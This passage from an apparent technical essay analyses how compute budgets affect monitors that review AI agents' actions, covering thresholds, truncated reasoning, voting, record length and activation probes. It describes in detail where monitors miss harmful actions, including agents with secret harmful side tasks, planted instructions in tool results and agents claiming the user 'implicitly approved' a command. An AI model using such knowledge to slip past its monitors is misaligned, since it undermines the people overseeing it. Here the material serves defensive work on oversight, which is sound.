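The developer wants a false alarm rate of 1%, which means flagging 10 harmless actions. Flagging only the actions that score 10 gives 20 false alarms (2%) and a catch rate of 60%. Any stricter threshold flags nothing. Software that searches for the best threshold with a false alarm rate at or below 1% will therefore report a catch rate of zero, even though the monitor can clearly distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

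*Agentic Commerce Bench* had this problem with a 1% limit on the share of harmless sessions blocked. So many harmless sessions tied for the highest score that the only threshold keeping the rate under 1% would have blocked nothing. The paper let the rate go over the limit, to as much as 1.9%, and reported the actual rates.

A longer scale helps less than its length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 15,406 candidate training examples. The models kept giving the same few numbers, so a scale of 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

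Scoring a text by the probability the model gives to its answer, as Ferrao and Kumar did, usually works better than asking the model for a number. Chegini and colleagues tried both with a 32-billion-parameter model. Without reasoning, and at a false alarm rate of 1%, the model caught nothing on five of nine test sets when it used stated numbers. With probabilities, it caught 94.9% on one of those five. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, so most of the failure probably came from ties among the stated numbers.

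The effect of reasoning depended on the kind of score. Reasoning raised the average catch rate from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated numbers, but lowered it from 30.6% to 16.8% with probabilities. A developer who used stated numbers at one budget and probabilities at another could not separate the effect of compute from the effect of the score type.

Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. The developer can then compare the budgets at a false alarm rate that both can reach, such as 2% in the example above, or flag a random half of the actions that score 10, which gives a false alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 30% on average. Random flagging allows a fair comparison, though few people would want to run a live monitor that way.

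### When the monitor stops answering

A developer can save compute by capping the total number of tokens a monitor writes, but if the monitor is a reasoning model, the cap can leave its answer empty. A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and the reasoning can use up all the tokens.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to give each of 100 prompts a single number for its risk. Half of the prompts were harmful. With a cap of 16 tokens, no model returned a valid score, because the models used all 16 on hidden reasoning. With a cap of 500, each model returned valid scores for 99 or 100 prompts and separated the harmful from the harmless essentially perfectly.

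Leong then tested o3 at several caps between 10 and 300 tokens. The harmful prompts ended with extra text that an automated search had produced to fool a different classifier.

| Input to o3 | Cap at which half the scores are valid | Cap at which 90% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harmless prompts | 46 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Harmful prompts with appended text | 117 tokens | 164 tokens |

A cap between these ranges can look safe when tested on ordinary traffic but leave many harmful prompts without a valid score. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve predicts valid scores on more than 99% of the simple harmless prompts, but only 13% of the harmful ones actually got a valid score.

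The comparison doesn't show that harmfulness itself makes o3 reason for longer, because the harmful prompts also differed from the harmless ones in content and length and had the strange text appended. Separating these effects would require testing long harmless prompts, harmless prompts with the same appended text, and harmful prompts without it. The result also comes from one model with one set of instructions. A monitor that has to read an agent's whole record will probably need far more tokens, since the one that Fayyazi and colleagues tested wrote an average of 1,823 tokens per review.

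If the software that reads the monitor's answers treats an empty answer as "safe", every failed review lets its action through. At the 80-token cap, a monitor with that default could catch at most 13% of the harmful prompts, though its false alarm rate would look excellent. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because every empty answer would count as the lowest possible score.

Leong's own software did the opposite by default, giving empty answers the maximum risk score. In an early screen with a 16-token cap, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate everything as dangerous, and Leong at first blamed their training. When Leong re-ran ten models, including nine of those 12, with a cap of at least 200 tokens, all ten gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.0. But two of the ten, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, still gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts.

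Similar failures affect other kinds of AI testing. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), fixed output limits cut off 65% of the answers on a general knowledge test and 57% on a medical one. The AI judge typically gave these unfinished answers the lowest marks, which made the questions look too hard for the models. Smaller models also failed more often to give an answer in a readable form. On the general test, they failed in 12.4% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the largest. Someone comparing a small monitor with a large one could easily mistake these failures for worse judgment.

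### Checks for silent failures

The first check is the valid-answer rate, the share of reviews that return a usable score. The developer should measure it separately for harmful and harmless actions, and for long and short ones. A correctly formatted answer can still be invalid. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), AI judges sometimes returned well-formed output with empty fields. Failures also depended on the type of input. One judge that was almost perfectly reliable in most settings often failed when it had to reason about Greek text.

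The truncation rate is the share of reviews that stopped because they hit a limit. Model providers usually return a stop reason with each answer, which is a better guide to truncation than error messages from the software that reads the answer. *templar* (2026), which describes a system that writes templates for radiology reports, found that 28% of 409 outputs were unreadable. Most of these were cut off, but the error messages often pointed to something else, such as an invalid character. In one trial, four out of five models hit a length limit even though the request hadn't set one, so developers should check for truncation even if they never set a limit.

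Both rates can look fine while something else is broken, such as a monitor that receives the wrong part of the record. The developer can catch this by regularly sending known harmful actions through the live monitor, without carrying them out, and checking that it flags them. If a monitor normally catches 83% of these planted cases, it has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses almost certainly mean a fault. The planted cases should include long and complicated ones, since a token cap is likely to affect those first.

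Finally, the software should record a failed review as unreviewed, not as safe or harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly labels unreadable judgments "unknown". Failed reviews lower a monitor's coverage, and dropping them from the test set hides that loss. At the 80-token cap, a developer who dropped them might report a catch rate near 100% when the true figure was 13%.

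When a review fails, the monitor can block the action, pass it to a person or review it again with a higher cap. Retrying with the same cap may not help. In *STEMGym* (2026), a test of AI models that operate electron microscopes, GPT-5 mini kept returning empty or unfinished answers under a 1,024-token cap however often the software retried. If the developer reruns failed reviews with a higher cap, the accuracy curve should include the compute for both attempts, and a very low cap may then save much less compute than it seemed to.

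## Longer reasoning and repeated votes

A developer can put more compute into a single judgment by letting the monitor reason for longer before it answers, or by running it several times on the same action and combining the votes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls the first method sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. Both mainly increase the number of tokens the monitor writes. In Fayyazi and colleagues' test, writing took roughly 70% to 85% of the compute for a cached review, so three votes that share one reading of the record would use about 2.4 to 2.7 times as much compute as one vote.

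Most of the research is on verifiers, models that check other models' answers, usually to maths problems. Longer reasoning and more votes often make these verifiers more accurate. They seem to help safety classifiers much less, and there is little evidence about monitors that judge an agent's conduct.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Until 2024, most trained verifiers were classifiers that read a solution and returned a score without writing anything. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models to say whether an answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version answered immediately, while another first wrote out a check of each step. The researchers usually ran the second version 32 times and averaged the scores.

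One of their examples is a word problem in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution took 20% off $10 instead of $20, as if $10 were the price of both services together. A conventional classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning recalculated the price, got a different answer and gave the solution 0.0015.

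The version that answered straight away did about as well as a conventional classifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning and the votes. The gain was larger on harder problems. When verifiers trained only on grade-school maths picked among several solutions to each problem, the reasoning version raised the share of correct answers from 90.6% to 91.1% in elementary maths and from 50% to 53.5% in abstract algebra. A monitor usually has to judge one action on its own, which may be harder than ranking several solutions to the same problem.

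In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) measured the accuracy of verdicts directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to label solutions to competition problems as right or wrong. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% as its answers grew longer, but training also changed the model itself, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone. Accuracy improved fastest early on, when length only fluctuated, and levelled off later while length kept growing. Measuring the effect of length alone would require testing the finished model with several different token budgets.

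Long reasoning may do little to improve judgments that are less clear-cut than maths. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to pick the best of several responses in 300 test cases. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model they had trained to write critiques. R1 lacked that training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

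### From mathematics to conduct

A maths verifier can redo a calculation or substitute the answer into the original equation. A monitor has no comparable way to check whether a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches meant the ones on the server. If the record leaves that unclear, longer reasoning can't resolve it. Maths verifiers also have plentiful training data, because a program can check final answers. Researchers usually report a maths verifier's overall accuracy, whereas a monitor needs a high catch rate at a false alarm rate well below 1%.

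Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, points out that a classifier's written reasoning adds no information to the text it has already read, so it can help only by making the verdict easier to work out. Na tested whether reasoning helps by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice to screen chatbot prompts and responses. Both versions used the same 127,465 examples, one with written reasoning and the other with only the labels. The reasoning version scored 81.35 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and catch rate, and the labels-only version scored 81.42. On a smaller model of a different type, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na gives this result less weight because it may reflect how that type of model generates text.

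Na also found that a small classifier with no written reasoning had a much higher catch rate than the reasoning classifier under a strict limit on false alarms. The reasoning classifier's scores bunched up near 0 and 1, which left few useful places to set the threshold. This fits Chegini and colleagues' finding that reasoning lowered the catch rate at a false alarm rate of 1%.

These small models learned to imitate written reasoning, and they judged short texts. Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a large reasoning model would judge an agent's record.

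Models that decide whether to refuse a request show a similar pattern. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with thinking on and off. The decision was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer and one became more willing to refuse. In a monitor, resetting the threshold would mostly remove a shift like this.

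Ri and colleagues also cut the model's reasoning short at several points and had it answer eight times from each point. Even after the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers varied only about as much as they would if 95% of them agreed. If monitors behave the same way, a developer could cut most of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy, provided the monitor still gives an answer when its reasoning is cut short. Testing this would take little compute. But deciding whether to refuse a single request is probably simpler than reviewing an agent's work, so refusal decisions may settle earlier than a monitor's verdicts.

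Reasoning looks more useful in the results closest to agent monitoring. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), a monitor that wrote no reasoning learned to classify stretches of an agent's thinking as leading to safe or unsafe actions, but it never became reliable enough to deploy. The paper suggests that the underlying model can't make this judgment without reasoning. The written reasoning in the second pass of Claude Code's monitor also seems to improve accuracy, though that estimate is rough. Reasoning may well help more with judging an agent's action than with judging a single message, because the monitor often has to trace what the user allowed through a long record.

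### When longer reasoning makes things worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In the simplest, the model read that someone had two items, such as an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities, and then had to say how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

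In the most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but the extra length may not have caused the drop. The model chose its own length in that experiment, and the researchers sorted five answers to each question from shortest to longest. A model that is already confused probably writes more. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both experiments, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

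The effect also varied between models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved on the problems with Python distractors as its reasoning budget grew. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high even with long reasoning.

None of these tasks involved monitoring, and the models date from 2025. But an agent's record is full of code and output irrelevant to whether the next action is acceptable, so monitors could easily have the same problem. A developer who tests longer reasoning only on short, clean records would probably miss it.

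Adding a few worked examples to the prompt may reduce the errors that longer reasoning can introduce. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models away from sensible guesses and towards plausible but misleading clues, and a few examples largely corrected this. A monitor can cache the examples with its other instructions, so they add little compute to each review.

Longer reasoning also gives a monitor more chances to report a fault that isn't there. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out faults in code. Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

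A monitor that flags an action whenever it finds any problem also raises more false alarms as it considers more points. Suppose each point has a 1% chance of leading it to see a problem that isn't there in a harmless action. If it considers ten points independently, its false alarm rate is nearly 10%.

McAleese and colleagues used a search to manage this trade-off. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code, and a separate scoring model chose among them, with an adjustable bonus for each extra fault a critique reported. A larger bonus produced critiques that were more thorough but contained more false claims. Much like a threshold, the bonus let the developer change the balance without retraining the critic.

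### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones, so that each vote is right 70% of the time. If the votes err independently, three votes are all right with a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of votes n, each right with probability p:

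chance that the majority is right = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are right.

However, a model that votes repeatedly on the same record often repeats its mistakes. Suppose every vote is wrong on one case in five, perhaps because a harmful command looks like routine maintenance. If each vote is right 70% of the time overall, it must be right 87.5% of the time on the remaining cases. Voting can raise accuracy on those remaining cases to nearly 100%, but overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

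| Votes | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, one case in five fools every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With three votes, the two monitors look almost the same, so a small gain from three votes is a poor guide to the gain from eleven. The share of labelled cases that every vote gets wrong is more informative. With five votes, that share is 0.2% if the errors are independent and 20% if the monitor gets the same fifth of cases wrong on every vote. A developer can measure it by running the monitor five times on each harmful action in the test set.

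Voting also lowers accuracy on cases the monitor usually gets wrong, because it makes the monitor's most common answer more likely to be the final verdict. If each vote has only a 40% chance of catching a particular harmful action, a majority of three votes catches it 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

### What voting does in practice

Two other studies show how much the results depend on the model. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had models check solutions to maths and logic problems chosen by hand for their difficulty. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had models label real-world claims involving numbers as true, false or conflicting. The table compares their results with those of Shi and Jin and of Liu and colleagues.

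| Task | Measure | One run | Several votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Heimdall | accuracy | 94.5% | 97.5% (64 votes) |
| Comparing general responses, DeepSeek-GRM | average benchmark score | 67.9 | 71.0 (32 votes) |
| Spotting wrong solutions, o1-preview | share spotted | 68.8% | 79.4% (5 votes) |
| Spotting wrong solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | share spotted | 22.5% | 17.5% (5 votes) |
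| Numerical claims, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | 44.8 | 46.2 (10 votes) |
| Numerical claims, GPT-4o-mini | F1 | 47.3 | 45.1 (10 votes) |

The results for the two models that looked for wrong solutions roughly matched the arithmetic. With one vote, o1-preview spotted well over half of the wrong solutions, and five votes raised that share almost to the 82% expected if its errors were independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too lenient, and more votes couldn't fix that. With one vote, it was right about 90% of the time on correct solutions, but it usually accepted wrong ones too, so a majority vote made it accept wrong solutions more often.

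Heimdall repeated some of its errors from vote to vote. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its accuracy levelled off at 97.5%, and nearly half of the original errors remained after 64 votes. If the errors had been independent, five votes would have raised accuracy to 99.8%. On the 2025 problems, accuracy levelled off at 96.0%, which is the fairer figure because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model. They describe the remaining errors as a bias in the model that more compute can't remove.

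DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built, gained 2.7 points when it went from one vote to eight, but only 0.4 more when it went from eight to 32. These figures overstate the benefit of voting, because the researchers had to add some randomness to the output to make the votes differ, and this made each single vote worse. One run without randomness scored 69.9, and 32 votes improved on it by only 1.1 points. The best single run, which may well be one without randomness, is therefore a better baseline for measuring what votes add.

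Voting also helps more when the votes differ in substance. DeepSeek-GRM makes up its own criteria for each case before it scores the responses, so separate runs can judge the same case by different criteria. Another judge in the same tests wrote varied critiques but gave nearly the same score each time, and eight votes raised its result by only 0.3 points. Safety classifiers may have the same problem. When Na had a reasoning classifier write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which leaves little for voting to correct.

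If votes vary, choosing among them can work better than counting them. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to rate each vote and discard the less reliable half. Eight votes filtered this way scored 72.0, higher than 32 unfiltered votes did. On the numerical claims, Chungkham and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick the best of ten lines of reasoning, which raised Llama's F1 to 53.2, compared with 46.2 for a majority vote. In one case, nine of the ten wrongly labelled a true claim about the 1956 Republican Party platform as conflicting, and the trained model picked the one that labelled it correctly.

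A monitor's developer may struggle to copy this. Chungkham and colleagues had 9,935 labelled claims for training, while Anthropic's test of Claude Code's monitor had only 52 real harmful actions. Synthetic actions could provide more examples, but a model trained on them might learn to recognise only the obvious cases.

Averaging the votes also gives a finer score, with no extra training. Ten yes-or-no votes give eleven possible values, which makes it easier to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. The developer can, for example, require eight or nine votes to flag rather than a bare majority. A stricter threshold helps because a majority of 11 votes in the 70% example still has a false alarm rate of 8%.

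### Stopping early

With a fixed number of votes, the monitor often keeps voting after the outcome is clear. The simplest way to save compute is to stop when the remaining votes can't change the result. For a majority of 19 votes from the 70% monitor, this takes about 14 votes on average.

Wald's sequential test saves more. It works like the card task, with votes in place of cards. A vote to flag is 7/3 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3, and a vote to pass multiplies them by 3/7. A vote to flag and a vote to pass therefore cancel out, so the test only has to track how far one side is ahead and stop when that lead reaches a chosen size.

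At a lead of four, the votes have shifted the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The share of wrong verdicts, e, is therefore about 1 in 31, or 3.3%. The average number of votes is:

lead × (1 − 2e) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 × 0.935 / 0.4 ≈ 9.3

A fixed majority needs 19 votes to be as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average, provided the votes are independent.

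A false alarm rate of 3.3% is still far too high for most monitors. If one action in a thousand is harmful, it means about 34 false alarms for every harmful action caught. But the lead needed to flag an action doesn't have to equal the lead needed to pass it:

| Lead needed to flag | Lead needed to pass | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average votes, harmless action | Average votes, harmful action |
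|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 96.6% | 0.11% | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 81.7% | 0.09% | 5.0 | 15.4 |

Requiring an eight-vote lead to flag an action cuts false alarms by a factor of 30 and adds less than one vote per harmless action. Harmful actions take twice as many votes, but they are too rare to affect the total much. Passing actions at a two-vote lead then halves the compute, but the monitor misses 18% of harmful actions instead of 3%.

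These are best-case figures because they assume that errors are independent across votes. If every vote wrongly clears a harmful action, a monitor that passes actions at a lead of four will pass it after four votes, and the verdict will be near certain according to the test. Developers should check how often every vote misses the same harmful action before they rely on early stopping.

Some actions are also ambiguous. If each vote has a 50% chance of flagging an action, reaching a lead of four on either side takes 16 votes on average, and the verdict is no better than a coin toss. The test therefore spends the most compute on the cases where more votes help least. It makes sense to cap the number of votes and send unresolved cases to a person or a different monitor. Even among ordinary cases in the 70% example, about 7% need more than 19 votes, though a quarter finish after four.

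Early stopping can also slow the agent down. A fixed set of votes can run in parallel, but a sequential test has to wait for each result. Fayyazi and colleagues measured 33 seconds for one reasoning review, so nine votes in a row would take about five minutes. Running the votes in small batches would shorten the wait but add a few unnecessary votes.

Zhao and colleagues used a cruder form of early stopping in their maths experiments. Their full method checked each candidate solution 50 times, which they estimated would cost about $650 for one hard problem with 200 candidates. They found they could instead check each candidate ten times, discard those that passed fewer than a fifth of the checks, and run the remaining checks only on the rest. Together with a limit on how many candidates could share the same final answer, this cut the number of tokens generated by about 70%.

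### Extra compute for hard cases only

A developer can also decide before the first vote how much compute to use on a case. Chungkham and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on each claim with those for known simple and complex claims. Claims that looked simple got one run, and the others got ten, from which the trained model picked the best.

This was 1.8 times as efficient as giving every claim ten runs, with no clear loss of accuracy. Llama's F1 was 53.9, compared with 53.2 when every claim got ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini's was 51.0, compared with 49.2. The sorting worked even though its precision was only 71% against human labels of complexity.

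Extra runs may even have reduced accuracy somewhat on simple claims. Chungkham and colleagues estimate that on about 34% of claims, the model abandoned a correct line of reasoning because it misread or over-analysed the evidence. For example, one claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed this and another gave the equivalent in US dollars, but the model treated the two figures as contradictory.

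The same sorting by apparent difficulty is riskier in a monitor. A complex claim that gets only one run still receives a verdict of ordinary quality, and nobody is trying to make it look simple. But a harmful action may look simple because the agent has misunderstood the task and issued a routine command, which would then get the least scrutiny. Sorting by suspicion, as Claude Code does, at least directs the extra compute towards possible harm.

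## Reading less of the record or using a smaller monitor

Longer reasoning and extra votes mainly increase how much a monitor writes. After an agent has worked for hours, reading can take more compute than writing, because the monitor may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens to judge one command. A developer can reduce this compute by giving the monitor less to read or by using a smaller model. Neither change necessarily makes the monitor less accurate, because some text lowers a monitor's accuracy, and a small monitor trained on the relevant failure can outperform a large one that has only instructions.

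### What it costs to read a long record

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which used nearly a billion tokens. A typical call to the model had 153,355 cached tokens, 804 new ones and 389 tokens of output. As the record grew, the average turn went from rereading 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth. At the company studied in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), requests to Claude Opus averaged about 480,000 tokens of input. The cache supplied 99.3% of that input, which cut the cost by 88.6%.

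A monitor that reads the whole record has to deal with the same lengths. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Suppose a monitor at those prices reads the typical record above and writes 1,823 tokens of reasoning, the average in Fayyazi and colleagues' test:

| | Without caching | With caching |
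|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | 77 cents | 8 cents |
| Writing the reasoning | 5 cents | 5 cents |

For this monitor, reading the record takes more compute than writing its reasoning once the record passes about 9,000 tokens without caching, or 91,000 with it. Writing took most of the compute in Fayyazi and colleagues' test because their records were much shorter, probably a few thousand tokens, judging by how little caching saved.

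The model skips the main computation for cached text, but it still has to read all of that text from the cache for every token it writes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that these reads used 3.7 watt-hours in the typical call, and that processing the same text from scratch would have added 9.3. By that estimate, caching saves about 70% of the energy, somewhat less than the 90% discount in price. Nobody has checked their energy model on records this long, so the figures are rough. The compute needed for these reads grows with the length of the record multiplied by the number of tokens written, so a shorter record also reduces the compute needed for reasoning.

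Deleting text partway through a session can cost more than it saves. Cached text can be reused only up to the first change, so *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of compressing agents' records, counts everything after a deletion as new input. Suppose a developer deletes a 20,000-token tool output from the start of a 150,000-token record, and cached text costs a tenth as much as new text. The next review costs as much as 130,000 new tokens, whereas reading the full record from the cache would have cost as much as 15,000. Each later review saves only as much as 2,000 new tokens cost, so it takes about 58 more reviews to recover the extra cost.

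It's better to decide in advance what the monitor won't read and leave it out every time, as Anthropic does with tool outputs. The shorter record can then be cached. The second pass of Claude Code's monitor also gets nearly all its input from the cache, because Anthropic changes only the final instruction between passes.

Caches also expire. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) bases its cost estimates on a cache that lasts five minutes. If a monitor reviews only an occasional action, each review may therefore cost full price for the whole record.

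### Evidence and persuasion

OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on this that seem to conflict. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the model that reviews code changes at OpenAI. Most earlier automated reviewers read only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but a change can break something elsewhere that the diff doesn't show. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code.

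The evidence comes from people who graded the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 still found many important problems, but a lot of its comments were wrong. The team added repository access and code execution together, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from reading more. The grades are also uncertain. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't their own. Trębacz had sometimes dismissed a comment and learned only after an hour of investigating that the model was right.

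The same team varied the reviewer's token budget and tested it on bugs that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Cutting the budget hurt accuracy more when a model had written the code than when a person had, so a small budget is a bigger problem for monitors of AI agents. The team counted only known bugs, so the results may understate what a deeper review would find.

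Claude Code's monitor, by contrast, did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic didn't publish figures for these variants, and the test set had only 52 harmful actions, so a small difference between them could easily be noise.

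I think the two results mostly fit together once we separate evidence that settles a question from text that distracts or persuades.

A repository can give a monitor evidence of whether a change breaks something, and the user's request can give evidence that the user wanted a file deleted. The agent's messages are mostly claims about its own conduct, and a monitor may believe the agent when it says the user "implicitly approved" a command. Tool results can show whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up, but they are long and can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic accepts that its monitor sometimes can't tell where such a number came from.

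### How much any monitor could do with the text

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a formula for the best result that any monitor could get from a given text:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of texts differs between harmful and harmless cases. It is 0 if every text is equally likely in both kinds of case, and 1 if no text can occur in both.

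Removing text cannot raise TV, so a perfect reader would never do better with less. If Anthropic's result is real, its monitor fell far enough short of a perfect reader that the easier reading task made up for the lost information.

Xu also built cases in which nothing in the conversation could reveal whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's data, such as another person's delivery address. The monitors had to judge whether it had. Some monitors also got a second run of the same request, with different data for the other customers in the system, or the customer's true data. Some got a rule for comparing the two.

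| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The conversation and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The conversation and the true data | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run, and it did no better than chance. Longer reasoning can't replace missing evidence, but the monitors also failed to use much of the evidence they did have until they were told how.

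A short instruction can therefore improve a monitor while adding very little compute. In another test, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type where an address should be. Seven models averaged 58.9%. Adding a one-sentence question about whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average to 83.8%. The models Xu tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may need less prompting.

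Developers can also take a deciding fact from a long output and pass it to the monitor without the rest. In 2026, Anthropic began telling Claude Code's monitor whether a repository was public or private before the agent sent code there. The monitor is now also told what unsaved work is at risk before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor on synthetic attacks before and after a set of changes like these, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also included new rules about handling data, so the extra facts may not explain the whole drop.

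### When the record gets long

Useful evidence is harder to find in a long record. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked monitors to find decisions in real coding sessions that the user later objected to. Three monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42.2% of the longest third. Long sessions may also be harder for other reasons.

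Reorganising the record recovered some of the loss. A program that made no model calls grouped the agent's actions by task and linked each action to its source, which raised the rate for the longest sessions by 10.8 percentage points. But regrouping a record as it grows changes text that the monitor has already read, which would reduce the savings from caching.

Longer sessions make some monitors less accurate but not others. When Xu lengthened sessions from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models got worse, by up to 39 points, and the others held steady or improved. A developer deciding how much text to cut therefore has to test the monitor they will deploy. Results from a different monitor that handles long sessions poorly could lead them to cut text that the deployed monitor needs.

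### Three kinds of monitor

A smaller monitor makes every token cheaper. The options also differ in what they can detect:

| | Probe | Small trained classifier | Large prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The agent's internal activations | Text | Text |
| Needs | Access to the activations, and labelled examples | Labelled examples | Written instructions |
| Detects best | What the agent itself represents, such as a statement it believes is false | Failures like those in its training data | Harms that depend on the situation or on what the user meant |
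| Cost per review | Almost nothing if the activations are available | As little as a millisecond on an ordinary processor | Seconds, and often several cents |

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a collection in which half the transcripts contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared each probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

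On one benchmark, the best probe scored a random harmful step above a random harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The difference in the share of harmful steps flagged could be much larger. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a probe on the agent with the largest gap flagged a share 25 to 28 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, a large open model that read the transcript.

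The added question need not take much compute. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes adding it to a temporary copy of the agent's cache, so no model has to read the record again. A question of a few dozen tokens is short compared with the roughly 1,200 new tokens in the typical call that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded.

These probes detect only what the agent knows to be false. An agent that deletes the wrong branches because it misunderstood the user believes it did as asked, so there may be no lie to find. The agents in the test had explicit instructions to misbehave, which makes them easier to catch. The probes also did far worse on the smallest agents. On long sessions, they raised too many false alarms unless the question specifically mentioned a hidden side task.

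*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes roughly matched medium-sized prompted or fine-tuned monitors, but its estimate of the compute saved leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations that the probes read. A developer who uses an agent through another company's API usually can't get those activations.

### Does a larger prompted model help?

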